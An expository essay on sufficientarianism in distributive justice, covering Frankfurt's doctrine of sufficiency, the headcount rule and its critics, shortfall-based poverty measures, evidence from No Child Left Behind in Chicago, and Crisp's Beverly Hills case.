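# Is it enough that everyone has enough? Objections to sufficiency thresholds as a complete theory of distribution

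## What sufficientarianism claims and what it denies

Sufficientarianism is a family of views about distributive justice, or how a society should share out goods such as income, health care and schooling. Its adherents hold that each person should have enough, which means reaching a threshold at which they no longer count as going short of the good in question. Timmer (2021), in *Justice, Thresholds, and the Three Claims of Sufficientarianism*, traces the idea's appeal to common intuitions about policy, such as that a state should meet its citizens' basic needs. Hardly any philosophers object to having a minimum threshold, but they disagree about whether it could be a complete theory of distribution, so that once everyone reached it, nobody could complain on grounds of justice that others had far more.

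### Frankfurt's doctrine of sufficiency

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt gave the view its classic statement in his 1987 article *Equality as a Moral Ideal*. He argued against economic egalitarianism, the doctrine that it is desirable for everyone to have the same income and wealth. He proposed instead a "doctrine of sufficiency", which holds that what matters morally about money is that everyone has enough. If everyone did, he wrote, it would be of "no moral consequence" whether some had more than others.

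The doctrine is only about money. Frankfurt made this clearer in 2015, when he reprinted the article in his book *On Inequality* under the title *Economic Equality as a Moral Ideal*. The book's other essay is about respect. In it, as Weithman notes in a review of the book, Frankfurt grants that all people may have a claim to the same things simply as human beings. He explains such claims by the need to respond impartially to a common humanity, not by any value in equality itself.

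The 2015 reprint also softens a crucial sentence, replacing the 1987 text's "no moral consequence" with "no special or deliberate concern". Taken literally, the older wording was too strong for Frankfurt's own purposes, because he accepted that equality can be useful as a means. An egalitarian policy might be indispensable for other social ends, and pursuing equality might even be the most feasible way of getting everyone enough. But he kept his main point, and Deveaux (2017), in *Re-evaluating Sufficientarianism*, quotes him as insisting in the 2015 book on "the moral innocence of economic inequality".

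In the opening pages he added in 2015, Frankfurt accuses the very affluent of "economic gluttony" and says that society should reduce both poverty and excess. If having enough is all that matters, it is not obvious why anyone should object to excess. Frankfurt objects because it harms the very affluent themselves, is ugly beside real poverty, and gives them opportunities to sway elections and regulation in their favor. None of these reasons requires the premise that a gap between two incomes is bad in itself.

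Frankfurt's quickest argument against that premise is that a government could abolish income inequality by making everyone equally poor, which nobody wants. This defeats anyone who makes equality the sole aim, but does little against an egalitarian who also cares how much people have. His deeper argument is that someone who measures her income against her neighbours' stops asking what she herself needs for the life she wants, which alienates her from her own interests. According to Weithman, Frankfurt tacitly assumes that a person's fair share is whatever she should care about when she judges her own resources. Weithman rejects this assumption because a woman might rightly ignore her neighbours' incomes in planning her life and still have a claim, as their equal, to the same share as they get. If so, Frankfurt's point is good advice about how to live, but his conclusion about justice does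 not follow from it.

### Three rivals and one example

Frankfurt's doctrine competes with three better-known views. Utilitarianism ranks distributions by the total welfare in them, regardless of who has it. Egalitarianism is the view that it is in itself bad, or unjust, for some to have less than others. Prioritarianism is the view that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. A prioritarian needs no threshold and makes no comparison between people, so a badly off person's gain would matter just as much if she were alone in the world.

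In easy cases, everyone agrees on whom to help. Casal (2024), in *Sufficiency, Nature, and the Future*, imagines two strangers, one starving and one slightly hungry. Four theorists could each give a different reason for feeding the starving one: it probably does more good in total, it narrows the gap between the two, it helps the worse off, and it helps the person further from having enough.

An example with two people, Ada and Ben, can separate the reasons. Their welfare is measured in units, and the threshold is 100. In distribution A, each of them has 100. In B, Ada has 121 and Ben has 169. In C, Ada has 49 and Ben has 256. The prioritarian in the table adds the square roots of the two welfare levels, which is one simple way to make a unit count for less the more welfare a person already has.

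| View | Measure | A (100, 100) | B (121, 169) | C (49, 256) | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | Total welfare | 200 | 290 | 305 | C, B, A |
| Egalitarianism | Gap between the two | 0 | 48 | 207 | A, B, C |
| Prioritarianism | Sum of square roots | 20 | 24 | 23 | B, C, A |
| Doctrine of sufficiency, applied to welfare | People with enough | 2 | 2 | 1 | A and B tie, then C |

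No two rows agree, though the figures simplify the rival views. An egalitarian who cared only about the gap would choose A over B even though both people are worse off in A. But most egalitarians, as Knight (2021) points out in *Enough is too much*, combine equality with other values and could well choose B. A prioritarian could also give so much more priority to the worse off than the square root does that C would rank last.

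### The positive and the negative thesis

The last row of the table rests on two judgements. The first is that C ranks last because Ada lacks enough there. The second is that neither equality nor priority should decide between A and B. Paula Casal named these the positive thesis and the negative thesis in *Why Sufficiency Is Not Enough* (2007), and the names are now standard. According to the positive thesis, it matters that people have enough to be "free from deprivation". The negative thesis "denies the relevance of certain additional distributive requirements", chiefly those of equality and priority, at least once everyone has enough. Shields (2012), in *The Prospects for Sufficientarianism*, replaced the negative thesis with a shift thesis, which holds that our reasons to benefit a person change at the threshold but do not disappear.

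Before Casal, Benbaji had already distinguished a positive from a negative claim in *The Doctrine of Sufficiency* (2005), but he divided them differently. His positive claim is that benefiting people has special importance where, and only where, they are badly off. The words "only where" already exclude priority for people above the threshold, so his negative claim concerns only comparisons. Most facts about who is worse off than whom, he says, have no moral significance.

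A person can hold either of Casal's two theses and reject the other. Someone who thinks it specially urgent to lift Ada out of C may still prefer A to B for the sake of equality, or B to A because it benefits the worse-off person. This is roughly Casal's own position. Farrelly (2007), in *How Sufficient is Sufficiency?*, summarizes Casal's conclusion as being that sufficiency can supplement equality and priority but cannot replace them. The opposite combination is less familiar, but a strict utilitarian holds it. He agrees that equality and priority have no force among people who have enough, because he thinks they have no force anywhere. But he sees nothing special about 100, and thinks a fall from 100 to 99 is exactly as bad as a fall from 200 to 199.

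Accepting the positive thesis therefore shows little about a theorist's other commitments. Axelsen and Nielsen, who defend both theses in *Sufficiency as Freedom from Duress*, call the positive one "rather uncontroversial". The negative thesis distinguishes sufficientarians from everyone else, and it needs its own argument. Knight points out that Frankfurt's claim that nothing else matters once everyone has enough does not follow from the importance of having enough. It is a further claim, and even a true and vivid account of how terrible deprivation is cannot establish it.

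Philosophers who ask whether sufficiency could be the whole of distributive concern have both theses in mind. *Why not More Equality?* explains why many people think it is the negative thesis that makes sufficientarianism a "complete and distinct" conception of justice. The conception is complete because no distributive requirement remains outside it, and distinct because no rival both gives a threshold the pivotal role and disregards the inequalities left over. The positive thesis alone supports only a floor that sits beside other concerns in a mixed theory, so objections to the complete theory can leave the mixed one unaffected. Casal thinks the version with both theses faces "decisive objections" when applied among contemporaries, but she expects some form of the positive thesis to survive in any plausible account of what the living owe to future people.

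Accounts differ on how much the negative thesis denies. Knight allows a believer in Frankfurt's doctrine to break the tie between A and B by choosing the larger total, since the doctrine excludes only equality and priority. The economists Alcantud, Mariotti and Veneziani (2022) state a broader denial, that society should not concern itself with distributive issues above the threshold at all. Casal also describes a weaker denial, on which equality may still give us a reason once everyone has enough, but one that is too weak, or shared by too few people, to justify coercion. Frankfurt's 2015 wording would fit this weaker version better than his 1987 wording.

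Timmer leaves the negative thesis out of his definition. He calls a view sufficientarian if it makes three claims. The priority claim is that benefits in some ranges take precedence over benefits in others, and not merely as a means to something else. The continuum claim is that at least two of those ranges belong to a single scale, such as welfare below 100 and welfare above it. The deficiency claim is that the lower range comes first. By this definition, a person can be a sufficientarian about reaching the threshold and an egalitarian about everything above it.

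### Choices that produce different versions

Every version of sufficientarianism needs a currency, meaning the thing people should have enough of. Frankfurt chose money, and counted a person as having enough when she is, or reasonably could be, content with what she has. Roger Crisp and Robert Huseby chose welfare. Martha Nussbaum chose capabilities, which are real opportunities to do or be something, such as to live a life of normal length or to enjoy bodily health. The choice affects how natural a threshold looks. Casal argues that needs have a point of satiation. Once the starving stranger has eaten enough, for example, more food cannot nourish him further. Welfare and resources have no such point, so a threshold for either looks arbitrary.

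A theorist may also set several thresholds on one scale, or let the threshold depend on what other people have. Huseby suspects that people find it harder to be content when they see many others doing much better. If he is right, growing inequality can push a person below the threshold even if she has no less than before, so sufficientarians have a reason within their own theory to limit inequality.

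Sufficientarians must also decide how to add up failures when not everyone can have enough. Suppose the threshold is 100 units, and Ada has 90 and Ben 40. Under the headcount rule, the best distribution is the one in which the most people have enough, so Ada and Ben each count as one person below the line, however far below they are. Another method is to add up the shortfalls, here 10 and 60, and choose the distribution with the smallest total. Crisp and Huseby prefer to give a benefit more weight the further below the line its recipient is, which amounts to prioritarianism that applies only below the threshold. Timmer warns that "priority for those below" is ambiguous in all such proposals. It can mean helping people who are under the line or lifting people over it, and a theorist has to say which prevails when the two conflict.

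The priority can be lexical or weighted. Under lexical priority, any gain on the first concern outranks every gain on the second, however large it is and however many people enjoy it. Crisp and Huseby claim lexical priority for people below the threshold, and *Thresholds, critical levels, and generalized sufficientarian principles*, a formal study of how to rank distributions, makes it a basic axiom. Under weighted priority, a large enough gain on the second concern can outweigh a gain on the first. Knight calls the resulting view weighted sufficientarianism. Lexical priority also appears outside threshold views. John Rawls, in his theory of justice as fairness, gave basic liberties lexical priority over equal opportunity, and equal opportunity over fairness in the distribution of resources. Timmer distinguishes the two by noting that Rawls ranked separate goods, whereas a sufficientarian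 ranks two ranges of the same good.

Last, a theorist must decide which principles apply above the threshold. The negative thesis rules out equality and priority there. Someone who rejects it can apply equality, priority, a principle of fair dealing in transactions, or some mixture. If people below 100 get lexical priority and prioritarianism applies to everyone above, the three distributions rank B, A, C, an order not found in the table.

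### Thresholds that matter in themselves

A person can care about a threshold without being a sufficientarian. Knight imagines that people need 100 pills to be free of severe pain and that any further pills have only decorative value. Utilitarians, egalitarians and prioritarians would all want everyone to have 100 pills, each on the basis of their own principle. The threshold matters instrumentally, because of what the pills do. If severe pain turned out to stop only at the 150th pill, all three would move the threshold to 150. Shields makes the corresponding point about policy in a 2016 book that Knight quotes. A government might secure enough education or health for everyone because it accepts a prioritarian principle of welfare, and then no principle of sufficiency would be needed to explain the policy.

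A sufficientarian who wants to rival these theories must also claim that reaching the threshold matters even after accounting for utility, equality and priority. This is hard to show because many attractive thresholds have an ordinary instrumental explanation. Casal cites evidence that above a certain level of resources people report no greater satisfaction with their lives, and that satisfaction in North America apparently peaked in the 1950s. A prioritarian about welfare can accept that finding, conclude that extra money matters little to the comfortable, and so give the same advice as the sufficientarian without giving any threshold moral weight of its own.

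One response places the threshold at satiation, the point beyond which nothing a society could allocate would make anyone better off in the respects that matter to justice. Knight reasonably sets this version aside, because if nobody can gain above the threshold, there are no gains there for people below it to take priority over.

Some writers whom readers take for sufficientarians value sufficiency as a means to something else. Elizabeth Anderson wants everyone to have sufficient capabilities so that citizens can stand to one another as equals, which makes her fundamentally an egalitarian. Frankfurt is hard to place. Knight thinks he can be read as pursuing broadly utilitarian goals through sufficiency of wealth, and some of Frankfurt's own pages fit that reading. He describes a person who could spend her spare money on slightly better meat every night or save it for an exciting ball game.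 The dollar that completes the price of the ticket may bring more satisfaction than all the dollars before it, and Frankfurt calls the point it crosses a utility threshold. A utilitarian could accept all of this. If the doctrine amounts to no more than this, it is a view about how money serves people's lives, and objections to treating a threshold as morally ultimate do not apply to it. Crisp, Huseby and Nussbaum cannot avoid those objections in this way, because the thresholds they defend are supposed to matter in themselves.

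## Frankfurt's scarce medicine: counting how many have enough

A principle that everyone should have enough gives little guidance when there is too little to go round. In 1987, Harry Frankfurt imagined ten people who each need at least five units of a resource, such as a medicine, to survive, when only forty units exist. Sharing the units equally would give each person four, and all ten would die, but giving five units each to eight people would save those eight. Frankfurt thought it would be "morally grotesque" to insist on equality in such a case. He suggested that the medicine could instead be distributed so that as many people as possible have enough, which is the headcount rule.

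Frankfurt then adds a forty-first unit. Eight people have their five units, two have none, and one unit is left over. He denies that the spare unit must go to one of the two, rejecting the intuitive principle that nobody should have more than enough while anybody has less. A person with no medicine needs five units to survive, so one unit would not save them. It could even do harm if a small dose is toxic, just as a little food may only prolong a starving person's agony. Frankfurt agrees that improving the condition of people in need should come first, but giving them more of a resource does not always improve their condition.

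Frankfurt qualified both parts of this argument. He called maximizing the number of people who have enough "especially compelling" when having enough means having what is needed to avert a catastrophic harm, such as death. He also accepted that moving closer to a threshold can help people who have not reached it. It may raise their chance of reaching it, and the extra resources may be worth having even if they never do, much as a collector may enjoy adding to a collection he will never complete.

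The case is a good argument against dividing doses equally regardless of the consequences, but a much weaker one for the headcount rule, because most of the rule's rivals would also save eight people. Four units do no more for a patient than none, so a utilitarian or a prioritarian who cares about how people's lives go would prefer two deaths to ten. An egalitarian who also values survival could save eight and draw lots to decide which eight. To tell the headcount rule apart from these views, we have to change the case.

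Chung (2016), in *Is Harry Frankfurt's "Doctrine of Sufficiency" Sufficient?*, revises Frankfurt's medicine example by asking what "enough" means. For Frankfurt, people have enough when they are reasonably content, and someone with barely enough to get along does not have enough at all. Five units barely keep a patient alive, so by this standard the distribution that saves eight people leaves nobody with enough. Chung keeps the survival threshold at 5 units for everyone but gives the ten people different thresholds of contentment, at 6, 6, 6, 7, 7, 8, 9, 10, 11 and 12 units. Making the six people with the lowest thresholds content uses all 40 available units. Maximizing the number of people who have enough therefore makes six people content and lets four die, though two of those four could have lived on the ten units the others received beyond what they needed to survive.

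Frankfurt could reply that he recommended the headcount rule most strongly where the line for having enough is also the line for survival, and here it is not. But he offers no other rule for cases where the two lines differ, and Chung thinks they differ in most practical situations. A sufficientarian can do better by adding a second threshold. Basili, Savaglio and Vannucci (2026), in *Sufficientarian Grading Rules and Rankings*, report that Robert Huseby has proposed one threshold at subsistence and a higher one at contentment. If people below the lower threshold get priority, the medicine saves eight people.

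### A small gain near the line, a large gain far below it

The example is more damaging to the headcount rule if partial doses help. Suppose the medicine relieves chronic pain instead of saving lives, each unit of relief does a patient as much good as the one before, and 5 units are enough. Carla has 4 units and Dan has none. A clinic has time to treat only one of them, and because they respond differently, treatment would give Carla 1 more unit or Dan 4. Under the headcount rule, the clinic should treat Carla, because she would then have enough, while Dan would still fall short at 4.

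This is the inverted priority objection, which says that the headcount rule favors a small gain for someone near the threshold over a large gain for someone far below it. Knight finds it in work by Richard Arneson, Paula Casal and several others. He also quotes the economist John Roemer, who complained in 2004 that the doctrine of sufficiency permits "extremely large trade-offs" of a worse-off person's welfare for a small improvement in a better-off person's. The objection gets its name because the rule reverses prioritarianism. Among people who lack enough, those nearest the threshold usually need the least help to reach it, so a clinic that wants the highest count will start with whoever is least badly off.

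The rule has a related fault when nobody can reach the threshold. Benbaji, who cites Arneson among the critics, imagines two people who will fall short whatever anyone does. One dies painfully at ten, and the other dies quickly and painlessly at twenty. Under the headcount rule, the difference between these lives does not matter, because each counts as one person without enough.

A defender might answer that doctors in an emergency leave the worst cases and treat the patients they can save. But that practice, like Frankfurt's original case, is attractive because the patients they leave would gain little or nothing from treatment, whereas Dan would gain four times as much as Carla.

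Economists often describe the conflict using the Pigou-Dalton principle, named after Arthur Pigou and Hugh Dalton. It holds that a distribution improves when some welfare or income passes from a better-off person to a worse-off one, as long as the giver does not end up below the receiver and everyone else stays where they were. The clinic's choice is not a pure transfer, because the two possible gains differ in size. But suppose Carla has 5 units and Dan has 1. Moving one unit from Carla to Dan leaves them with 4 and 2. This is an improvement under the Pigou-Dalton principle but a loss under the headcount rule, because the number of people with enough falls from one to none. The headcount rule would even support the reverse transfer, taking one of Dan's 2 units to raise Carla from 4 to 5.

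Frankfurt's ranking also conflicts with the Pareto principle, as the economists Bossert, Cato and Kamaga point out in *Thresholds, critical levels, and generalized sufficientarian principles*. Under this principle, any change that makes someone better off and nobody worse off is an improvement. If Dan rises from 0 to 4 while Carla stays at 4, the number of people with enough is still zero, so the headcount rule ranks the two situations equally. A theorist can easily remove this conflict by using total welfare to break ties in the headcount. The combined rule still favours giving the clinic to Carla, though, because the headcounts in her case are not tied.

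### Three ways to measure falling short

The headcount is only one way to measure how far a group is from everyone having enough. Let z be the threshold and x a person's level. Her shortfall s is z − x if she is below the threshold and zero if she is at or above it. Three measures, each of which a policymaker would try to make as small as possible, are:

- Headcount: the number of people with x < z
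- Total shortfall: Σ s, the sum of everyone's shortfalls
- Squared shortfall: Σ s², the sum of the squares of those shortfalls

James Foster, Joel Greer and Erik Thorbecke combined all three in a 1984 family of poverty measures. For a population of n people, the formula is P = (1/n) Σ (s/z)^α, where z is the threshold, s is a person's shortfall, and the sum covers only people below the threshold. Setting α to 0 gives the proportion of people below the threshold, 1 gives the average shortfall as a fraction of the threshold, and 2 gives the average of the squares of those fractions. If the population and the threshold stay fixed, these measures rank distributions in the same order as the three simple sums.

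With a threshold of 5, the clinic's options come out as follows.

| Option | Carla, Dan | Headcount below the line | Total shortfall | Squared shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treat neither | 4, 0 | 2 | 6 | 26 |
| Treat Carla | 5, 0 | 1 | 5 | 25 |
| Treat Dan | 4, 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Total shortfall and squared shortfall both favor treating Dan, and both escape the inverted priority objection, because a smaller gain for a better-off person can never outweigh a larger gain for a worse-off one on either measure. The measures differ when the gains are equal. If treatment would bring either patient 1 unit, the total shortfall is 5 whichever patient the clinic treats, while the squared shortfall is 25 if it treats Carla and 17 if it treats Dan. Squared shortfall therefore gives priority to the worse off and satisfies the Pigou-Dalton principle for transfers among people below the threshold, while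 total shortfall does neither.

Applied to doses, however, squared shortfall does worst of the three in Frankfurt's original case. Equal shares of four leave ten people one unit short each, for a score of 10. Saving eight leaves two people five units short each, for a score of 50. A hospital that minimized squared shortfall would therefore let all ten people die. Total shortfall is 10 either way, so by that measure saving eight people is no better than saving none. With eight saved, minimizing either measure would also mean giving the forty-first unit to one of the two dying patients, whom it cannot help.

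The trouble comes from measuring medicine rather than its effect on patients. If the formulas measured welfare, a patient who dies with four units would count as being as badly off as one who dies with none, and all three formulas would favor saving eight. Frankfurt himself was concerned with money, which resembles doses more than welfare, so his case is still a useful warning to anyone who wants to replace the headcount with a more sensitive measure. Before adding up shortfalls, they need to know that a smaller shortfall leaves a person better off.

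### Priority below the threshold

Squared shortfall is one simple version of the repair that Crisp and Huseby prefer, which is prioritarianism below the threshold. Knight thinks that a sufficientarian who aims to give people enough, or as close to enough as possible, escapes the inverted priority objection. This is right about Carla and Dan if the repair is squared shortfall, but only when reaching the threshold adds no bonus of its own.

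Bossert, Cato and Kamaga's formal version of Crisp's proposal shows this dependence. For each person below the threshold, they convert welfare into a value that rises ever more slowly as welfare rises, which gives priority to the worse off. They then subtract a constant for each of these people. The constant may exceed its required minimum, and any excess is a fixed penalty for each person who lacks enough.

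For Carla and Dan, we can add a penalty of p to the squared shortfall for each person left below the threshold. Treating Carla then scores 25 + p, and treating Dan scores 2 + 2p, where lower is better. Once p exceeds 23, treating Carla is again the better choice. As the penalty grows, the ranking approaches the headcount rule, and Bossert, Cato and Kamaga note that their general family includes Frankfurt's criterion as a limiting case.

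They exclude that case by adding a Pigou-Dalton requirement for transfers in which the giver starts at or above the threshold and ends below it. Any positive penalty for pushing someone below the threshold violates this requirement, because a transfer can be so small that the good it does the receiver is less than the penalty. The remaining rankings have one fewer parameter, and the headcount is no longer one of their limiting cases.

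A sufficientarian therefore has to decide whether crossing the line matters apart from the welfare it brings. If it does, a small gain that lifts someone over the line will sometimes count for more than a larger gain for someone worse off, and the objection returns in a milder form. If it does not, the threshold only marks where special concern for people stops. Crisp and Huseby can accept the second answer, but it is more awkward for Frankfurt. Chung argues that the doctrine of sufficiency can solve its problems only by adopting prioritarian commitments, which many people would regard as egalitarian, and he calls this embarrassing for a doctrine whose main purpose was to defeat economic egalitarianism. Still, someone who gives priority to the worse off only until they have enough concedes much less to equality than someone who gives it at every level.

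Benbaji tries to avoid even this concession. He regards the headcount rule as an uncharitable reading of a doctrine that Frankfurt never developed into a definite ethics of distribution. On his own reading, the threshold is a "priority line" for helping the badly off, and reducing their number matters only derivatively. Someone below the line keeps her full claim to help even if nobody can lift her over it. But Benbaji's basic version gives no extra priority to the worse off of two people below the line. He reasons that a bad life gives someone an urgent claim because it is bad, and that the claim is no more urgent if the life is worse than someone else's bad life. Among people on the same side of the line, Benbaji favors the larger total benefit, so Dan would get the treatment because a benefit of 4 is larger than a benefit of 1.

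One of Benbaji's own examples shows a problem with this. The line is at zero, and everyone below it is badly off. In outcome A, Alice is at −9 and Bob at −4. In outcome B, Alice is at −10 and Bob at −1. The basic version favors B, because Bob gains 3 units and Alice loses only 1. This is hard to reconcile with a special concern for the badly off, since Alice is much worse off than Bob and loses so that he can gain. It is not inverted priority in the strict sense, though, because B is favored only because Bob's gain is larger than Alice's loss.

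According to Basili and colleagues, Benbaji later accepts several thresholds, with higher priority attached to lower ones. A second threshold at −5 would put Alice below it and Bob above it, and could reverse the verdict. Two people between the same two thresholds would still have equal priority, however different their levels. Benbaji could add another threshold to handle each new example, but with enough of them his view becomes hard to distinguish from ordinary prioritarianism among the badly off.

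Cato and Chung, in *Welfarism and continuity in ethical theory*, take the complaint about jumps further. They want a ranking to be continuous, so that very small changes in people's welfare do not abruptly change how it treats them, and they connect this to Aristotle's principle of treating like cases alike. According to Basili and colleagues, even the best sufficientarian ranking that Cato and Chung consider, which has two thresholds, jumps at the sufficiency threshold. Basili and colleagues reply that the problem disappears if people's levels come in a finite number of steps, because any ranking is then continuous in the mathematical sense. This answers the formal complaint but does little about the moral one, because a person one small step below the line may still be treated very differently from a person on it.

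### Axioms for counting heads

Given how badly the headcount rule treats Dan, it is worth asking which assumptions would commit someone to it. Chambers and Ye (2023), in *Haves and Have-Nots*, identify four that are together equivalent to ranking distributions by the number of people with enough:

- Society can compare any two distributions, and its comparisons are consistent with one another.
- It makes no difference which person has which share.
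- People whose shares are the same in both distributions do not affect the comparison.
- If everyone starts with the same share, and a change to one person's share makes society worse off, no change to any other single person's share can then make things better.

The fourth, which Chambers and Ye call "sufficientarian judgment", is the distinctive one. In their illustration, two people start at 5 and one falls to 0, which makes society worse off. Raising the other from 5 to 7 cannot then make up for any of the loss. A headcount works the same way. If the fall to 0 reduced the number of people with enough, then 5 must have been enough, so the person who goes from 5 to 7 was already counted.

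Their proof also works in the other direction, from the assumptions to the headcount. Suppose shares came in three grades: good, middling and bad. If everyone starts at middling and Alice falls to bad, society is worse off. By the fourth assumption, raising Bob from middling to good would not help. But by the third, it must help, because Bob's improvement has to count the same whatever Alice has. This is a contradiction, so there can be at most two grades. If it also makes no difference who the people are, then only the number of people in the higher grade matters.

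Chambers and Ye describe sufficientarian judgment as a strongly egalitarian property, because it does not let a richer person's gain compensate for a poorer person's loss. It still leads to a rule that neglects Dan, because the assumptions allow only two grades, "enough" and "not enough". If 0 and 4 are both "not enough", Dan's four units of relief do not count as a gain.

They add that where welfare really has only two levels, any impartial way of adding it up will maximize the number of people at the higher one. Even leximin, which helps the worst-off person first, then the next worst-off, and so on, will do this. The two levels in Frankfurt's case were life and death, which explains why so many views agreed about it.

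The four assumptions do not require a minimum. The shares that count as enough could also be everything below a cap, or everything between a floor and a cap, unless we further assume that more is never worse. Basili and colleagues therefore call "sufficientarian judgment" a misnomer. Their own approach separates grading people from ranking distributions. A grading rule marks each person 1 for having enough or 0 for not having enough. They prove that a grading rule uses a fixed standard of sufficiency exactly when having more never lowers a person's grade, other people's shares do not affect it, and the same share earns the same grade whoever has it. Several alternative combinations can meet the standard, such as better health with less education or the reverse.

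A headcount is one way to turn these grades into a ranking of distributions. Basili and colleagues also characterize two rankings that use each person's distance from the standard, counted in steps to the nearest acceptable combination. One minimizes the average distance, and the other minimizes the largest distance, then the next largest, and so on. Both favor sending the clinic to Dan, because treating him instead of Carla reduces the sum of the distances from 5 to 2 and the largest from 5 to 1.

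Basili and colleagues argue that a sufficiency standard is primarily a benchmark. It shows that some remedy is needed, but a government could design the remedy on quite different principles. On this view, a headcount might be a fair measure of how many people lack enough but a bad guide to whom to help. The suggestion is sensible, but it is hard to use a headcount only as a measure once people's jobs depend on improving it.

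### Schools judged by a pass mark

American schools have provided a large-scale example of this kind of headcount. Under the No Child Left Behind Act of 2001, the government judged schools largely by how many pupils scored at or above a proficiency standard. The scarce resource is teachers' time. A pupil just below the standard may need only a little help to raise the count, while one far below it may make great progress without raising the count.

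In *Left Behind by Design*, Neal and Schanzenbach (2010) studied how pupils' scores in the Chicago public schools changed after the No Child Left Behind Act was introduced in 2002 and after the district introduced a similar program in 1996. They used a difference-in-difference design, which compares the changes in different groups' results after a reform, to see whether stronger and weaker pupils had fared differently. After both reforms, reading and math scores rose noticeably among pupils in the middle of the achievement distribution, but not among the least academically advantaged. An earlier version, Neal and Schanzenbach (2007), reports only mixed evidence of gains among the most advantaged.

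One would expect this pattern if teachers concentrated on pupils whose result they could change. The required standard also varied between grades and years. Neal and Schanzenbach conclude from the results for fifth and sixth graders after the 1996 reform that the choice of standard affects how teachers divide their time among pupils of different abilities. If so, moving the pass mark changes which pupils teachers neglect but does not end the neglect.

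Test scores alone cannot show what teachers were doing, but other evidence is consistent with a focus on pupils near the passing mark. In slides on the study, Neal and Schanzenbach (2012) cite Jennifer Booher-Jennings's qualitative research in Texas on how teachers changed their behavior. They also quote a press account in which someone recalls, "We were told to cross off the kids who would never pass." The instructions were also to cross off pupils who were certain to pass, which left the ones in between.

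The American educators' association ASCD summarized the study in *Left Behind by Design*, which reports that the act probably did not help, and may have harmed, more than 25,000 pupils in Chicago. The claim of harm is weaker than the claim that they missed out, because the published results show that the weakest pupils failed to gain, not that they lost ground.

The evidence comes from one city, and a defender of the headcount rule could say that it counts against a badly designed incentive rather than a moral principle. On this view, a proficiency standard is an administrative cutoff and need not be taken as the point at which a child has enough education. The objection has some merit, since the trouble in Chicago may partly reflect a common problem with rewarding people for hitting a number. VoxEU's *Many US children are left behind by design* notes the irony that supporters of test-based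 accountability wanted to bring business practices into schools while economists were trying to explain why private firms rarely tie performance pay to objective measures.

But the defense does not go far enough. Suppose the pass mark did show when a child has enough education, and teachers wanted only to do what was best by the headcount rule, with no reward at stake. They would still have reason to pass over a child who could learn a great deal without reaching the mark, and to help a child who needed only one more correct answer. If schools had to reduce the total shortfall instead, any progress by a child below the mark would count. If they had to reduce the squared shortfall, the same number of extra points would count most when the child furthest behind earned them.

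## Crisp's Beverly Hills case: inequality among people who all have enough

Sufficientarians and egalitarians can agree that the child furthest below a pass mark has a claim on her teacher's time, but they disagree about people who are all comfortably above the threshold. The best-known case about such people comes from Crisp's *Equality, Priority, and Compassion* (2003), in which someone can give fine wine to either 10 Rich people at a welfare level of 80 or 10,000 Super-rich people at 90. The wine would raise the welfare of each person in the chosen group by 2 units.

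| Option | 10 Rich | 10,000 Super-rich |
|---|---|---|
| Give no wine | 80 | 90 |
| Lafite 1982 for the Rich | 82 | 90 |
| Latour 1982 for the Super-rich | 80 | 92 |

Crisp calls this the Beverly Hills case and uses it against prioritarianism. He scores each unit of welfare so that rising from level 1 to 2 is worth 100, rising from 2 to 3 is worth 99, and so on down to 1 for rising from 100 to 101. On this scale the Lafite is worth 21 + 20 for each of ten people, or 410 in total. (Crisp prints 390, a slip that does not affect his argument.) The Latour is worth 11 + 10 for each of 10,000 people, or 210,000. A prioritarian who adds up these values would therefore give the Latour to the Super-rich.

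Crisp is directly criticizing a more complicated version of prioritarianism, which gives less weight to additional beneficiaries the better off they are. This weighting prevents tiny benefits to thousands of well-off people from outweighing large benefits to a few who are badly off. But it can also rank giving Lafite to ten people above giving Latour to ten thousand. Crisp finds this "somewhat absurd" and draws the much broader conclusion that "once recipients are at a certain level, any prioritarian concern for them disappears entirely".

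The absurdity does not rule out giving the Rich some priority. The simpler prioritarian avoids it and still gives them some, since their wine is worth 41 per person and the Super-rich's only 21. Temkin (2003), in *Egalitarianism Defended*, similarly points out that neither prioritarians nor egalitarians have to give the Rich absolute priority. To test whether the Rich should have any priority at all, the two groups need to be the same size. Crisp considers that version and thinks neither gift would be better than the other. His case against priority depends on this judgement, because when one group is a thousand times larger, most theories will favor it anyway.

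### Is the example about priority or about wine?

Because wine is a luxury, people may not care whether any millionaire gets it, and so may not care which one does. Crisp anticipates this objection in a footnote, where he assumes that there is a lot of wine and that it is not a trivial benefit, and invites anyone who disagrees to think of some other good.

That substitution makes his conclusion harder to accept. Suppose ten Rich and ten Super-rich people all have painful knees, and a surgeon has time to treat only one group. The operation would benefit each patient by the same 2 units. Some people who would toss a coin over the wine might want the surgeon to treat the Rich, because their lives have gone less well. Crisp could reply that these people wrongly imagine anyone in pain to be badly off overall. But if the coin toss seems right only for luxuries, his example is persuasive partly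 because the benefit is wine.

The name of the case can also mislead. Temkin admits that he first misread it as a choice between an actress who makes $20 million a film and an actor who makes $1 million. Beyond some point more money may not improve a person's life, so someone might be indifferent between the two because they seem equally well off. An egalitarian would then be indifferent as well. In his reply to Temkin, *Egalitarianism and Compassion* (2003), Crisp concedes that the labels are misleading, though he had said that his numbers stood for welfare. In *Sufficient Level and Beverly Hills*, Cholewa spells out the case in three ways to see how the details affect people's first reactions, and ends by proposing a sufficientarianism with two thresholds.

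Temkin's reaction to giving either group the wine is "A pox on both alternatives!" He thinks that indulging the Rich or the Super-rich further makes an unfair world still more unfair, because millions of children die each year from preventable causes. He holds this even if nobody could divert the resources to the children. Crisp answers that the case contains no such children, since the two groups are the only people in its world. The person choosing is like a god who can rain wine on either group.

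Treating the case as its own world also rules out one of Temkin's replies. Temkin had suggested that an egalitarian might measure inequality by people's total distance from the median. In the real world both groups are far above the median, so giving wine to a Rich person or to a Super-rich person would increase inequality equally. In Crisp's world, though, the median starts at 90 and the total distance from it starts at 100. That total falls to 80 if the Rich get the Lafite and rises to 120 if the Super-rich get the Latour. An egalitarian therefore has some reason to favor the Rich, and has to defend doing so.

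### What a compassionate spectator would feel

Crisp still needs to explain why the worse off should have priority below some level but not above it. He borrows Adam Smith's impartial spectator, who considers everyone's situation from a distance and has no favorites. Utilitarians have often imagined this spectator as benevolent, wanting people to have as much welfare as possible no matter who has it. Crisp's spectator is compassionate instead. She puts herself in the place of everyone affected and cares more about people the worse off they are. Compassion responds to a lack, so it stops once someone has enough welfare for a sufficiently good life, and Crisp thinks their claim to priority stops there too.

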